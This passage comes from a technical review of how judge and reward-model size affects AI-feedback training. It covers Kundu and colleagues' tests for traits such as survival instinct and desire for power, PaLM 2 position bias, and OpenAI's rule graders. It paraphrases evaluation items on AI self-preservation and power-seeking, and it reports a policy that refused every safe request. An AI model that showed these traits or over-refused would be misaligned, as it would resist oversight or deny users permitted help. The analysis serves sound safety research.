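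The test used 1,000 questions from each set except the survival set, which has 953. Most questions give a statement, such as one about shaping the world's politics to serve the speaker's own goals, and ask whether the assistant would say it. One answer, "Yes" or "No", is harmless and the other is risky. The reward model scores each answer separately and gets the question right if the harmless one scores higher. The share of questions it gets right is its "win rate". Answers in the survival set are longer, and some questions there have more than one risky option, so guessing would score 45% instead of 50%.

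All five sizes of reward model trained on the same labels. Kundu and colleagues expected performance to improve steadily with size, but it did not rise consistently from 6.4 to 52 billion parameters, then rose sharply at 175 billion. The 52-billion-parameter model did reasonably well on survival, risk-seeking and desire for power, but lagged on the other six sets. Survival was the easiest trait to detect. They called the change a "phase transition" and compared it to grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises after long training. The comparison is loose, because grokking happens to one network over time, while this jump is between networks of different sizes.

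The spacing of the model sizes somewhat exaggerates the jump between 52 and 175 billion parameters. That step is a factor of 3.4, compared with 1.7 to 2.4 for the earlier steps, and covers about 37% of the whole range on a logarithmic scale. A reward model that gained the same amount with every doubling would therefore make over a third of its progress there. The spacing does not explain why Kundu and colleagues found little consistent progress before that step. Because they had no model between the two sizes, their curves cannot show whether the rise was abrupt or spread over the whole gap.

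They conclude that identifying these traits "necessarily requires more capable models". That is too strong, because the experiment used only one amount of training data and a smaller reward model might have learned to identify the traits from more labels. The size at which such abilities appear also depends on the task. In earlier Anthropic work on moral self-correction, the ability to avoid harmful output on instruction emerged at 22 billion parameters. OpenAI's later work on rule grading found gradual gains with size.

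### Principles about the good of humanity

In a second experiment, Kundu and colleagues replaced the 20 trait principles with nine about humanity in general. One is to choose the reply that someone who "deeply loves humanity" would prefer, and another is to choose the reply that is less existentially risky for the human race. As before, the judge compared each pair using one principle drawn at random.

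They built two sets of labels in this way. For the first, they kept the trait questions and replies and changed only the principles. For the second, they had a model generate more traits and wrote 97,706 new questions about a much wider range of behaviour. Reward models trained on either set did little better than guessing on most traits until 175 billion parameters, where performance jumped. The researchers concluded that the humanity principles "appear to be effective only at 175B". At that size, the two reward models came close to the trait model on some traits. On self-identity, where they did worst, they chose the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so this result is clearly better than guessing but still weak.

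The researchers suggest that self-identity has little to do with the good of humanity. An AI that insists it is a continuous individual is not obviously a threat to anyone, so a principle about humanity alone gives a judge little basis for choosing between replies. The curves for each trait, shown in the appendix, follow the same pattern as the averages. On every set of questions, small reward models did much worse than large ones, survival was the easiest trait, and self-identity was the hardest.

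The first set of labels is the paper's best evidence on whether judges follow principles. The judge, questions and replies were the same as for the trait model, so any difference between the two 175-billion-parameter reward models must come from the principles. The trait model did better on the nine trait sets, especially self-identity, and worse on the 438 comparisons from 2022. The 175-billion-parameter judge therefore did not simply apply the same generic preference regardless of the principle. Kundu and colleagues do not report how many verdicts changed with the principle. They also did not repeat the comparison with a smaller judge, which might have shown at what size judges begin to respond to the principle.

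The trait model may also have learned something broader than its individual principles. It had some success on traits outside its training, including narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. This generalization is useful for safety, but it means that a high win rate on the nine sets need not reflect 20 separate principles. A reward model that only favored responses in which the assistant sounds modest and cautious about itself could do well on most of the sets.

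### Replies from small and large generators

The size of the model that wrote the replies also mattered. Kundu and colleagues trained three reward models of 175 billion parameters, each on replies from a different generator (6.4, 22 or 175 billion parameters), and kept the questions, principles and judge the same. The reward model trained on the smallest generator's replies consistently did best on the nine sets.

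The researchers tentatively suggest that a small model's two replies are more likely to differ in meaning than a large model's. If both replies to a question about shutdown say that people should decide, the principle favors neither, and the judge can only choose by wording or structure. The reward model then learns patterns unrelated to the trait. The researchers tried to make the large generator's replies more varied by raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often. This made almost no difference, probably because it changed the wording but not the content. If this explanation is right, even a large judge can end up applying superficial preferences when the two replies don't differ in meaning.

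The jump in win rate with reward-model size also depended on the generator. It was large with the two smaller generators, but there was no jump with the largest generator because no reward model reached a high win rate on its replies. So whether a reward model learned a trait did not depend on its size alone.

On the 500 crowdworker comparisons of harm, the larger trait models were less accurate than the smaller ones, although the largest still beat a reward model trained only on human judgments of helpfulness. The humanity model trained on the same questions and replies showed a similar trend with size, and Kundu and colleagues suggest that the shared data may explain the similarity. The decline may therefore come more from the narrow range of questions than from the specific principles displacing a general sense of harm. The humanity model trained on a wider range of questions did consistently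 better on these comparisons.

Even the small humanity models identified ordinary harm fairly well, though they failed on most of the traits. A reward model can apparently learn to identify harm in general from a judge's labels while it is still too small to learn the more specific distinctions.

### Yes, no and the scoring threshold

The win rate measures only which answer scores higher, not by how much. Combined with a question format that encourages a habitual answer, this could make steady progress look like a jump.

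If the reward model scored "No" above "Yes" whatever the statement, it would get a perfect score on questions where "No" was always the harmless answer. Kundu and colleagues do not say how often "No" is the harmless answer, but a later test in their paper gives a clue. Policies trained with the humanity principles answered "No" to nearly every question in the same format and scored about 50%, so "Yes" must have been the expected answer about half the time. Most of the nine sets come from the same collection and are probably balanced in the same way. If so, always preferring "No" would score about 50%, and the high win rates at 175 billion parameters reflect a real ability to tell the statements apart, though the suddenness of the change is still in doubt.

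To see how the habit could hide progress, let d be the average amount by which the reward model scores harmless answers above risky ones, and b the strength of its preference for "No". Both are in units of the random variation between questions. The habit helps on the half of the questions where "No" is harmless and hurts on the other half, so that

win rate = ½ Φ(d + b) + ½ Φ(d − b)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that the harmless answer comes out ahead. The table shows the win rate as d rises in equal steps, for a reward model with no habit and for one with a strong habit.

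| Average separation d | Win rate with no habit (b = 0) | Win rate with a strong habit (b = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 51% |
| 2 | 98% | 58% |
| 3 | over 99% | 75% |
| 4 | over 99% | 92% |

Without the habit, most of the improvement comes in the first step. With it, the win rate barely changes at first and then rises steeply, although the reward model improves by the same amount at each step. If each step were one increase in model size, the right-hand column would look much like a phase transition.

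Such a habit is plausible because the reward models were trained on full replies to open questions, while most test answers were a single word. The survival set had longer answers, more like the training data, and was also the easiest. The format can't be the whole explanation, since the 52-billion-parameter model also handled risk-seeking and desire for power, which used the yes/no format. Those traits may just have been easier to separate.

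Kundu and colleagues report only win rates. The average difference between the two scores would have settled the matter, because in a balanced set the habit cancels out and leaves d.

### Later work on sudden jumps

The idea that some abilities are emergent was already common in 2022, when *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) argued that these abilities could not have been predicted by extending the trend from small models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps in performance came from the choice of metric. If a task requires five correct tokens in a row and the chance of getting each one right rises from 60% to 80% to 95%, the chance of getting all five right rises from 8% to 33% to 77%.

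Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large public benchmark appeared with one of two metrics. One required an exact match with the correct text, and the other gave credit only when the correct option received the highest probability. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the second metric with a continuous one for Google's LaMDA models, the jumps in performance disappeared. Kundu and colleagues' win rate also gives credit only when the correct option receives the highest probability.

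Schaeffer and colleagues say that false jumps can also appear when a test has too few questions to detect a small model's slight ability, or when too few large models are tested. The first problem hardly applies here, because the sets have 1,000 questions. The second clearly does, because no model tested has between 52 and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues add that their results do not rule out real emergent abilities.

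*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) generalizes the argument about metrics. Even if a model's underlying score changes smoothly with size, the probability that it exceeds a fixed threshold can change sharply. A claim of emergence is stronger if it holds with a different metric and a different prompt, and when the easy and hard parts of a test are scored separately. Kundu and colleagues scored the nine traits separately and the jump remained in most of them, but they did not change the metric.

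A continuous metric does not always remove a jump, and it can be misleading. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 language models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options, the models stayed at the level of guessing until their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below about 2.2. Accuracy then started to rise, as did the probability of the correct option, a continuous measure. The Brier score, the continuous metric that had made LaMDA's jumps disappear, improved before that point. But a model that spreads its probability evenly over the options gets a better Brier score than one that is confidently wrong, without knowing any more answers. Similarly, a reward model that lost its preference for "No" could improve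 on some continuous metrics without learning anything about a trait.

Luck in training is another possible cause. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last layers of two small Qwen2.5 models 80 times with different random values, then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up a tenth of the mixture, the 0.5-billion-parameter runs split into two groups. One scored near zero because it did not give a valid answer letter, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter runs all scored around that level or above. The split also appeared in the loss, so the scoring threshold did not cause it. A researcher with one run per size could therefore see either a jump or a smooth rise, depending on the random values.

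Kundu and colleagues show one result for each size and set of labels, and do not mention repeated runs. Bad luck in a single run probably doesn't explain why their 52-billion-parameter reward models were weak, because the weakness recurred with both kinds of principles and with replies from two of the generators. But all the reward models of that size presumably started from the same pretrained model, so anything it failed to learn in pretraining would have weakened them all.

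Some jumps seem to be real changes inside a model. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied small open Pythia models, with ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeat what had followed it. Some runs at the smaller sizes never learned to do this, while all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The ability appeared within a short stretch of training, when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. The researchers copied these attention patterns into a version of the model from just before that point and recovered most of the ability. The tasks were far simpler than recognising a desire for power, and the models were over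 a hundred times smaller than a 52-billion-parameter model.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of such abilities as contested. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps in performance but not others.

Even if the jump at 175 billion parameters was real, it would probably occur at a smaller size in later models. Zhao and colleagues found that when more than a fifth of the mixture was devoted to MMLU, all 80 of the smaller models also scored around or above the level of guessing, so the size required fell as the relevant data increased. Du and colleagues found that models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters performed about equally well on a task once they reached the same pretraining loss. They also note that in 2023, LLaMA with 13 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter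 GPT-3 on MMLU because it had trained on more and better-filtered text.

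## Google's PaLM 2 labellers in three sizes

In *RLAIF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) asked three sizes of PaLM 2, Google's main family of language models at the time, to choose between the same pairs of summaries, and checked the choices against human ones. Google never published parameter counts for PaLM 2, so judge size here mostly means Google's own tiers: Extra Small (XS), Small (S) and Large (L). Google has since replaced PaLM 2 with Gemini, and a current model of any given size would probably score higher.

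### Agreement with human raters

The summaries came from a dataset of about 92,000 comparisons that OpenAI had built for a 2020 study. Each comparison has a Reddit post, two machine-written summaries of it and a human rater's choice of the better one. The judge read the instructions, the post and both summaries, and wrote out its reasoning. The researchers then ended the prompt with "Preferred Summary=" and read off the probabilities the judge gave to "1" and "2", much as Bai and colleagues had done with "(A)" and "(B)". They ran each comparison again with the summaries swapped and averaged the two results.

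PaLM 2 XS agreed with the human choice on 62.7% of pairs, S on 73.8% and L on 78.0%. The paper's 2023 version used 2,851 pairs, and the 2024 revision, which added two dialogue tasks, used 3,000 to 4,000 per task. With samples this large, each figure has a standard error of less than one percentage point, so chance does not explain either increase.

It is harder to tell whether accuracy levels off as the judge gets larger. It rises 11 points from XS to S and only 4 from S to L, but without parameter counts, nobody outside Google knows how much the tiers differ in size. The score also has a ceiling well below 100%, because people disagree about which summary is better. OpenAI's researchers had estimated that two human raters agree on 73% to 77% of comparisons in this dataset, and Lee and colleagues took this as a sign that L performs rather well.

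That comparison favours the judge, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human rater had expressed higher confidence, about a fifth of the dataset judging by their numbers. Human raters would presumably also agree with each other more often on these clear cases. The filter affects the size comparison too, since it removes the close calls, where a larger judge might help most.

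### The position each judge favoured

The swapped runs also gave the researchers a measure of position bias, namely how often a judge chose the same position both times.

| Judge | Agreement with human choice | Same position chosen in both orders | Position chosen in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| XS | 62.7% | 56% | second, 99% of the time |
| S | 73.8% | 21% | second, 91% of the time |
| L | 78.0% | 18% | first, 94% of the time |

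XS chose the second summary in both orders on 55% of all pairs and the first in both orders on fewer than 1%. A judge that guessed at random would also choose the same position twice on half of the pairs, but it would choose each position about equally often. XS is therefore strongly biased towards the second position. The bias changes direction between S and L, so it doesn't simply shrink towards zero as the judge grows. A developer who always put some default response second to correct for the small judge's bias would make things worse with the large one.

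Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models judge more by content and less by position, and that the greater position bias of small judges could partly explain why they agree less with people. How much it explains matters because position bias is easier to reduce than poor judgement about summaries. One way to reduce it is to have the model judge each pair in both orders and average the results.

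### How much of the size effect is position bias

Call a pair position-bound if the judge chooses the same position in both orders. Let s be the share of such pairs, d the judge's accuracy on them after averaging, and c its accuracy on all the others. Its overall accuracy is then

A = s × d + (1 − s) × c

The formula is valid only if A and s come from the same pairs and the same prompt. Lee and colleagues met this condition by measuring both on their evaluation set, with detailed instructions and written reasoning. This gives A and s for each size, but the paper does not report d, so the table shows what c would have to be under two assumptions about d.

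| Assumed accuracy on position-bound pairs (d) | c for XS | c for S | c for L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 80% | 84% |
| 60% | 66% | 77% | 82% |

With d at 50%, the three judges are nearly equally accurate on pairs where position does not decide the verdict. With d at 60%, XS is far behind the other two on those pairs. If XS had been position-bound on only 18% of pairs, like L, and nothing else had changed, its accuracy would have risen from 62.7% to about 74% with d at 50%, or to about 65% with d at 60%. Position bias would then account for roughly 70% of the gap between XS and L in the first case and 15% in the second.

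The value of d can differ from 50%, because a judge that picks the second summary in both orders may still prefer one of the summaries, and averaging can recover that preference. For example, suppose the judge gives the second position a probability of 70% when summary A is first and 90% when A is second. It chooses the second position both times, but A's average probability is (30% + 90%) / 2 = 60%, so the judge prefers A overall.

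In fact, under a simple model of the bias, averaging removes it entirely. Let m be the judge's preference for A in log-odds, and let b be a constant amount that it adds to whichever summary comes second. The averaged probability of A is

½ σ(m − b) + ½ σ(m + b)

where σ is the logistic function. This is above one half exactly when m is positive, whatever the value of b. On this model a position-bound pair is one where the preference m is weaker than the habit b. The judge's verdicts on such pairs should be better than guessing and worse than its other verdicts, which puts d somewhere between 50% and c.

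In practice, these judges wrote a fresh argument for each order, so their preference could change with the swap. Bai and colleagues also found that written reasoning tends to push the probabilities close to 0 or 1. When the two orders then disagree, their average is near 50%, and small random differences decide the verdict. Both effects pull d back towards 50%.

The first row of the table also makes XS look better than it is. The pairs that are not position-bound are those where the judge's preference was strong enough to overcome its position bias, and these are probably the easier ones. They make up 44% of the pairs for XS and 82% for L. XS's 79% accuracy on its smaller, probably easier set is therefore a weaker performance relative to L's 80% than the one-point gap suggests. Even if d were exactly 50%, removing XS's position bias would probably not raise its accuracy to 74%.

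Position bias probably explains a substantial minority of the accuracy gap between XS and L, perhaps half, and less able judgement explains the rest. Position bias explains very little of the gap between S and L under any assumption, because the two have almost the same share of position-bound pairs. Lee and colleagues could have settled the matter by reporting accuracy separately for the position-bound pairs.

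XS's verdicts look mediocre by the first measure but close to guesswork under the stricter rule, which requires the right choice in both orders. Under that rule, XS would score between 29% and 35%, compared with 25% for a judge that guesses, and L would score between 67% and 69%.

Some developers discard pairs on which the judge's choice changes with the order of the responses, instead of averaging the two judgments. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), the judge chose the same response in both orders on about 80% of pairs, close to the figure for PaLM 2 L, and the developers trained on only those pairs. With a judge like XS, this method would discard more than half of the data.

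### Instructions, examples and repeated sampling

Before comparing sizes, Lee and colleagues compared ways of prompting the judge, using only L. With a one-sentence prompt to pick the better summary, L agreed with human raters 76.1% of the time. A more detailed prompt raised agreement to 77.4%. It defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and was modelled on the guidelines OpenAI gave its human raters. Having L write out its reasoning as well raised agreement to 78.0%.

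This is the closest the paper comes to testing whether a judge applies a written standard, and the standard made little difference. The human raters had worked from almost the same guidelines, so a judge that relied on them heavily should have gained more than 1.3 points. L's preferences without the guidelines were evidently close to them already. Under one guideline, it matters more that a summary is understandable than that it is free of grammatical errors. A pair with a clear but ungrammatical summary and a grammatical but confusing one would test whether L applies this guideline. The overall score doesn't show how L handled such pairs, or whether there were any.

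More detailed instructions had mixed effects on the two dialogue tasks, helpfulness and harmlessness, so the researchers went back to a one-sentence instruction for the training runs on those tasks. For helpfulness, they asked the labeller for the "most helpful and honest response" and had it write out its reasoning. For harmlessness, they asked which response was more harmful and gave two worked examples, without having the labeller write out any reasoning.

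Adding eight worked examples to the prompt cut L's agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%, although the prompt still fitted in the model's context. Averaging the results of 16 written arguments, sampled with some randomness, gave 72.8%, compared with 78.0% for a single argument without randomness. Bai and colleagues had seen a small gain from averaging five arguments. Lee and colleagues found that agreement fell steadily as the randomness increased, and suspect that the arguments became worse.

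L with eight examples therefore did worse than S with the best prompt, so a ranking of judges by size depends on the prompt. Lee and colleagues tested all three sizes with the prompt that had worked best for L. Small models write weaker arguments, and XS might have done better with a short instruction and no reasoning. If so, the published gap between XS and L is partly due to the prompt.

### A judge no larger than the policy

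Lee and colleagues then trained policies on the labels. Each policy started as PaLM 2 XS fine-tuned on human-written summaries, and this fine-tuned model was also the baseline. People preferred the policy's summaries to the baseline's 71% of the time when L was the judge, and 68% of the time when the judge was XS, the same size as the policy. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

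The 15-point gap in agreement thus shrank to 3 points in the final comparison. The reward model probably explains part of this. The judge's labels were averaged probabilities, and on pairs where its choice depended on position, the average is often close to 50%. Such a near-tie does the reward model little harm, but it counts as a full error in the accuracy figure if it falls on the wrong side. The reward model trained on XS labels agreed with human choices on 66.4% of a held-out set, slightly better than the XS judge's 62.7%. The two figures come from different pairs, so the comparison is rough, but a model trained on many noisy labels can be more accurate than the labels themselves.

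Length may matter too, since people tend to prefer longer summaries. The policy trained on L's labels wrote summaries of 164 characters on average, compared with 132 for the baseline. Lee and colleagues estimated the win rates at equal length, using a regression on the ratio of the two lengths, and got 59% for both policies. After this correction there is no sign that the larger judge helped, though the researchers call the method imperfect.

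Label quality still matters. In an appendix, Lee and colleagues trained two policies on labels from L that differed only in the prompt. The labels agreed with human raters 76.1% of the time for the first policy and 78.0% for the second. Against the baseline, the first policy won 63% of comparisons and the second won 67%. If win rates reflected differences in skill, the second policy should have beaten the first about 54% of the time. When people compared the two directly, it won 59% of the time, or 55% after the length correction.

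A 1.9-point gain in label agreement seems to have improved the policy more clearly than the 15-point gain from XS to L. Chance and measurement are the likely reasons. The policy that won 67% in the appendix used the same judge and prompt as the one that won 71% in the main experiment. Two evaluations of apparently the same recipe therefore differ by 4 points, which is more than the difference in win rate between the XS-labelled and L-labelled policies. Comparing those two policies directly would have been more sensitive than comparing each with a weak baseline.

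The researchers also tried dropping the reward model and having a language model, apparently of the same small size, score each summary during training. The resulting policy beat the baseline 74% of the time and the XS-labelled policy 60% of the time, or 56% after the length correction. The reward model seems to lose some of the information in the judge's verdicts.

Lee and colleagues found that a reward model trained on only 128 labels from PaLM 2 L reached about 60% accuracy, and one trained on 5,000 came close to the accuracy reached with the full dataset. Because extra labels added so little, they recommended spending the money on a larger judge. They estimated that, at 2023 prices, a GPT-4 label cost about $0.06, with the pair judged in both orders, and a human label cost $0.67.

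### Judge size when the policy learns directly from the verdicts

A second Google team repeated the comparison without a reward model. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had the policy write two new responses at every training step, had the judge choose between them, and immediately updated the policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They call this online training because the judge compares responses from the current policy, whereas offline DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons that people made in advance.

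The policy was again PaLM 2 XS, and the first task was again summarising Reddit posts. The table shows how often Gemini Pro, a newer Google model, preferred the online policy's summary to each of four alternatives.

| Opponent | XS judge | S judge | L judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without preference training | 82% | 87% | 95% |
| Offline DPO on human choices | 36% | 47% | 82% |
| Reward model trained on L's labels | 41% | 52% | 82% |
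| Reward model trained on human labels | 50% | 64% | 87% |

Judge size affects the trained policy much more here than in the earlier study, and the step from S to L matters most. Agreement with human raters, by contrast, rose 11 points from XS to S and only 4 from S to L. A difference of a few points in agreement can evidently come with a large difference in what a policy learns.

One explanation is that the pairs get harder, because both responses come from the same policy, and as it improves they become more alike and both fairly good. Lee and colleagues had dropped the close calls from their test, so it could not have shown an advantage of L on them. Guo and colleagues also used a prompt without written reasoning, and they used the judge's verdicts directly, without a reward model that could smooth out the small judge's errors. When they replaced the L judge with a reward model in online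 training, the resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons with the policy that learned directly from L.

The evaluator may also exaggerate the gap. Gemini Pro is itself a large Google model, and its judgements may be closer to those of PaLM 2 L than to those of human readers. Policies trained with the L judge also wrote significantly longer responses, which automatic evaluators and people both tend to favour. Guo and colleagues showed that their L-trained policy still did best when people compared summaries of similar length, but they did not check this for the smaller judges. Human raters scored the XS-trained policy's summaries 3.41 out of 5, about the same as those of the policy from human-trained reward models (3.38) and offline DPO (3.46). The L-trained policy scored 3.95 in the human comparison with offline DPO. The ranking of L above XS is therefore probably right, though the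 size of the gap is uncertain.

The team also trained a policy larger than its judge. On helpful dialogue, a PaLM 2 S policy trained with the XS judge beat the baseline 77% of the time and offline DPO 59% of the time. With the L judge, it beat them 92% and 89% of the time. A judge smaller than the policy can still improve it, since choosing between two answers is easier than writing a good one, but the larger judge improved it much more.

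### A clause about length

Unlike Lee and colleagues, Guo and colleagues also varied the criterion the L judge applied. They told it to choose the more helpful response in one run, the "helpful and short" one in a second and the "helpful and very short" one in a third. The average response length was about 120 tokens in the first run, about 90 in the second and about 40 in the third.

The original instruction had made responses longer, so the new instructions went against the judge's generic preference, and many of the pairs must have been conflict pairs. The policy could hardly have cut its responses to a third of their length unless L had followed the clause on a large share of those pairs. Human raters' quality scores fell from 4.08 out of 5 for helpful responses to 3.72 for short ones and 3.26 for very short ones, compared with 3.19 for the baseline.

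This is good evidence that a large judge from 2023 could apply a simple clause against its default preference. But a clause on length is about the easiest to apply, because length is obvious from the response. Guo and colleagues had the models and prompts to test XS and S with the short-response instructions but did not, so it is unknown at what size PaLM 2 judges begin to follow such a clause.

### Small judges trained on human choices

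The most direct counter-evidence on size comes from outside Google, in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024). The paper compared four judges that supplied labels for the same policy, the open model OPT with 1.3 billion parameters. The judges were OPT with 125 million parameters, OPT with 1.3 billion, Llama 3 with 8 billion and GPT-4, whose size is unpublished. The first three judges produced policies that did about equally well, although the largest of the three had 64 times as many parameters as the smallest. In some cases the 125-million-parameter judge produced a better policy than GPT-4 did.

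The three smaller judges never read a principle, however. Tao and Li first trained each of them on part of a large set of human choices between helpful and harmless responses, again with DPO. A judge's score for a response was then

r(x, y) = β log( π_after(y | x) / π_before(y | x) )

where x is the prompt, y the response, β a constant, and the two π are the probabilities that the judge gives to the response after and before this training. The score is high if training made the response more likely. The response with the higher score won the comparison. Only GPT-4 worked from written instructions, based on those of Lee and colleagues, and it had to work out from them what the human raters would like.

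The small judges are effectively reward models. They had learned a single fixed preference from thousands of examples, and Tao and Li used a separate reward model to test the policies against much the same preference. A tiny model can plausibly learn what a particular group of raters prefers, and Kundu and colleagues found something similar when their small reward models learned to recognise ordinary harm. Tao and Li's result does not show whether a tiny model can apply a new instruction. To change the preference, they would have needed new human labels and another round of training.

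Tao and Li's human labels were also far from perfect. In their analysis, when the 125-million-parameter judge disagreed with the human rater, the judge had chosen the better response nearly half the time. If the labels are that noisy, judges of very different ability can appear equally accurate. Tao and Li also had GPT-4 compare policies trained on the weak judge's labels with policies trained on human labels, and the win rates were close to 50%. With 100 prompts per comparison, the standard error is about 5 percentage points.

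### Other tasks and other labellers

Lee and colleagues varied judge size only for summaries. Their helpfulness and harmlessness results all come from L. Human raters found 88% of the responses from the policy trained on L's labels to be harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 64% for the baseline. The paper doesn't show whether XS could have supplied labels of that quality.

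A single judge's accuracy can differ a great deal between tasks. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a Tencent study, used GPT-3.5 as the judge, had it write out its reasoning, and averaged its results over both orders of the answers. People checked 500 verdicts in each category and found the judge right on 78% of open questions, 56% of mathematics problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions, the last no better than guessing. The judge gave higher scores to detailed, well-presented answers whether or not they were correct.

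The policy trained on these labels won more comparisons than before, but the share of its responses that people found satisfactory fell by 4.58%. Win rates, which both Google studies also report, can therefore rise while responses get less useful. Li and colleagues fixed much of the problem without a larger judge by giving GPT-3.5 the correct answers to the mathematics and multiple-choice questions, which raised its accuracy to 80% and 82%. Satisfaction after training then rose by 2.08%, so a judge's knowledge can matter more than its size on tasks with a checkable answer.

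Results from models that also take images as input are broadly consistent with Google's findings. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) used online DPO to train LLaVA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on verdicts from either a judge of the same size or a 34-billion-parameter version. The smaller judge improved the trained model overall, and the larger one seemed to improve it more consistently across benchmarks.

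Developers have mostly acted as if larger judges were better, without publishing a test of this. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, started with judges as small as Qwen3-14B and later replaced its weaker general chat models below 70 billion parameters with models such as GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B. The replacements were also the newest open models available, so generation changed along with size. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains Claude Haiku 4.5. It treats training on scores from the larger Claude Opus 4.5 as the upper limit of performance, and training on Haiku's own scores as the weak baseline to improve on.

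## OpenAI's rule graders in four sizes

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) used 21 narrow statements about a single response, for example that it contains a short apology or that it is judgmental. Google's researchers had given their PaLM 2 judges broader criteria, such as which summary was better overall. The OpenAI judge, called a grader, answers only yes or no to each statement, and written rules then decide which response is better. Mu, Helyar and colleagues tested graders of four sizes on every statement. OpenAI published no parameter counts, so size here means training compute relative to the largest grader. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used the method since the launch of GPT-4.

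### How yes-or-no answers become a reward

Mu and colleagues objected that a principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the judge to decide what counts as harm. Human raters given vague instructions have the same problem. In one OpenAI experiment, some raters favoured responses about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which does not help users in other countries.

The researchers therefore specified which kind of response each type of request should get. A request for criminal advice should get a hard refusal, which contains only a brief apology and a statement that the assistant can't help. Someone who expresses a wish to self-harm should get a soft refusal, which includes an apology that acknowledges their feelings and encouragement to seek help. The assistant should comply with harmless requests, including those that only mention harmful material, such as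 a request to classify a hateful post.

The grader reads one response, one statement and a few worked examples, and the developers measure the probability that its next token is "yes". Separate rules determine whether a trait is good or bad. For example, encouraging the user to get professional help is required in a soft refusal and undesirable in a hard one. The grader therefore only has to recognise the trait, while a judge applying a constitution also has to prefer the response that the principle favours.

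The total reward for a response is

R_total = R_rm + Σ wᵢ φᵢ

where R_rm is the score from a reward model trained only on human judgements of helpfulness, each φᵢ is a probability derived from the grader's answers, and each wᵢ is a weight. Most of the φᵢ are the probabilities of single statements. Five others are the probabilities that the response belongs to a class, from "ideal" down to "contains disallowed content", and the developers compute these by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant statements.

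They fit the weights on about 6,700 prompts with four synthetic responses each, by minimising the average of

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

over pairs that the rules had ranked. The loss on a pair is zero once the better response leads by at least 1.

Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house. One response apologises and refuses in a single line, while the other refuses and adds a paragraph about why burglary is wrong. If the helpfulness reward model scores them 1.0 and 2.5, the rules have to favour the short refusal by 2.5 points to bring the loss to zero. With a weight of −3 on "is judgmental", a grader that gives the statement a probability of 5% for the short refusal and 90% for the lecture contributes 2.55 points. A grader that gives 90% and 95% contributes only 0.15, and the lecture still scores higher. The conflict between the rule and generic preference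 is therefore settled in this sum rather than by the judge, but the lecture can still come out ahead if a weak grader fails to tell the two responses apart.

The policy trains directly on the total reward, so the rules never pass through a second reward model that might learn them badly. OpenAI had that problem with human comparisons. Its first policy trained on them refused every safe request in the test set, because the data contained too few examples of refusals marked as bad. After the researchers fixed this, human evaluators on the team found no disallowed content in the policy's responses, but it complied with only 85% of safe requests. The policy trained with rules and the largest grader scored 97% both on avoiding disallowed content and on complying with safe requests.

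### Accuracy at four sizes

The researchers measured the graders against their Gold set, 518 synthetic responses that they had labelled by hand, marking whether each statement was true. Their largest grader, Large, is comparable in size to GPT-4 but was trained on a much reduced mix of data. The other three used small fractions of its effective compute.

| Grader | Share of Large's training compute | Mean accuracy | Gain per tenfold increase in compute since the previous size |
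|---|---|---|---|
| XSmall | 0.001% | 43.8% | |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 12 points |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 10 points |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 8 points |

Accuracy rises by about 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute over the whole range. The rise looks gradual, unlike the jump that Kundu and colleagues found between reward models of 52 and 175 billion parameters.

The gains shrink partly because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The share of wrong answers falls from 56% to 32%, 25% and 6% across the four sizes, so Large makes about a quarter as many errors as Medium. Large also took 200 times as much compute as Medium, with no grader in between, so accuracy could still jump somewhere in that range.

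### Constant answers from the small graders

XSmall's mean accuracy of 43.8% is below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions. A grader can do worse than chance if it tends to give the same answer every time. For example, if 97% of the responses contain no threats, a grader that always answers "yes" to the statement about threats is right only 3% of the time. The figures for individual statements suggest that XSmall did this.

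| Statement about the response | XSmall | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses threatening language | 2.9% | 97.6% | 97.7% | 99.6% |
| Uses insulting language | 2.0% | 66.1% | 92.2% | 99.2% |
| Contains disallowed content | 7.4% | 92.5% | 92.9% | 96.9% |
| Is judgmental | 77.2% | 87.3% | 87.2% | 91.2% |
| Contains a short apology | 38.5% | 60.9% | 66.9% | 90.9% |
| States an inability to comply | 5.6% | 94.4% | 29.1% | 98.3% |
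| Gently encourages seeking help | 74.6% | 34.5% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
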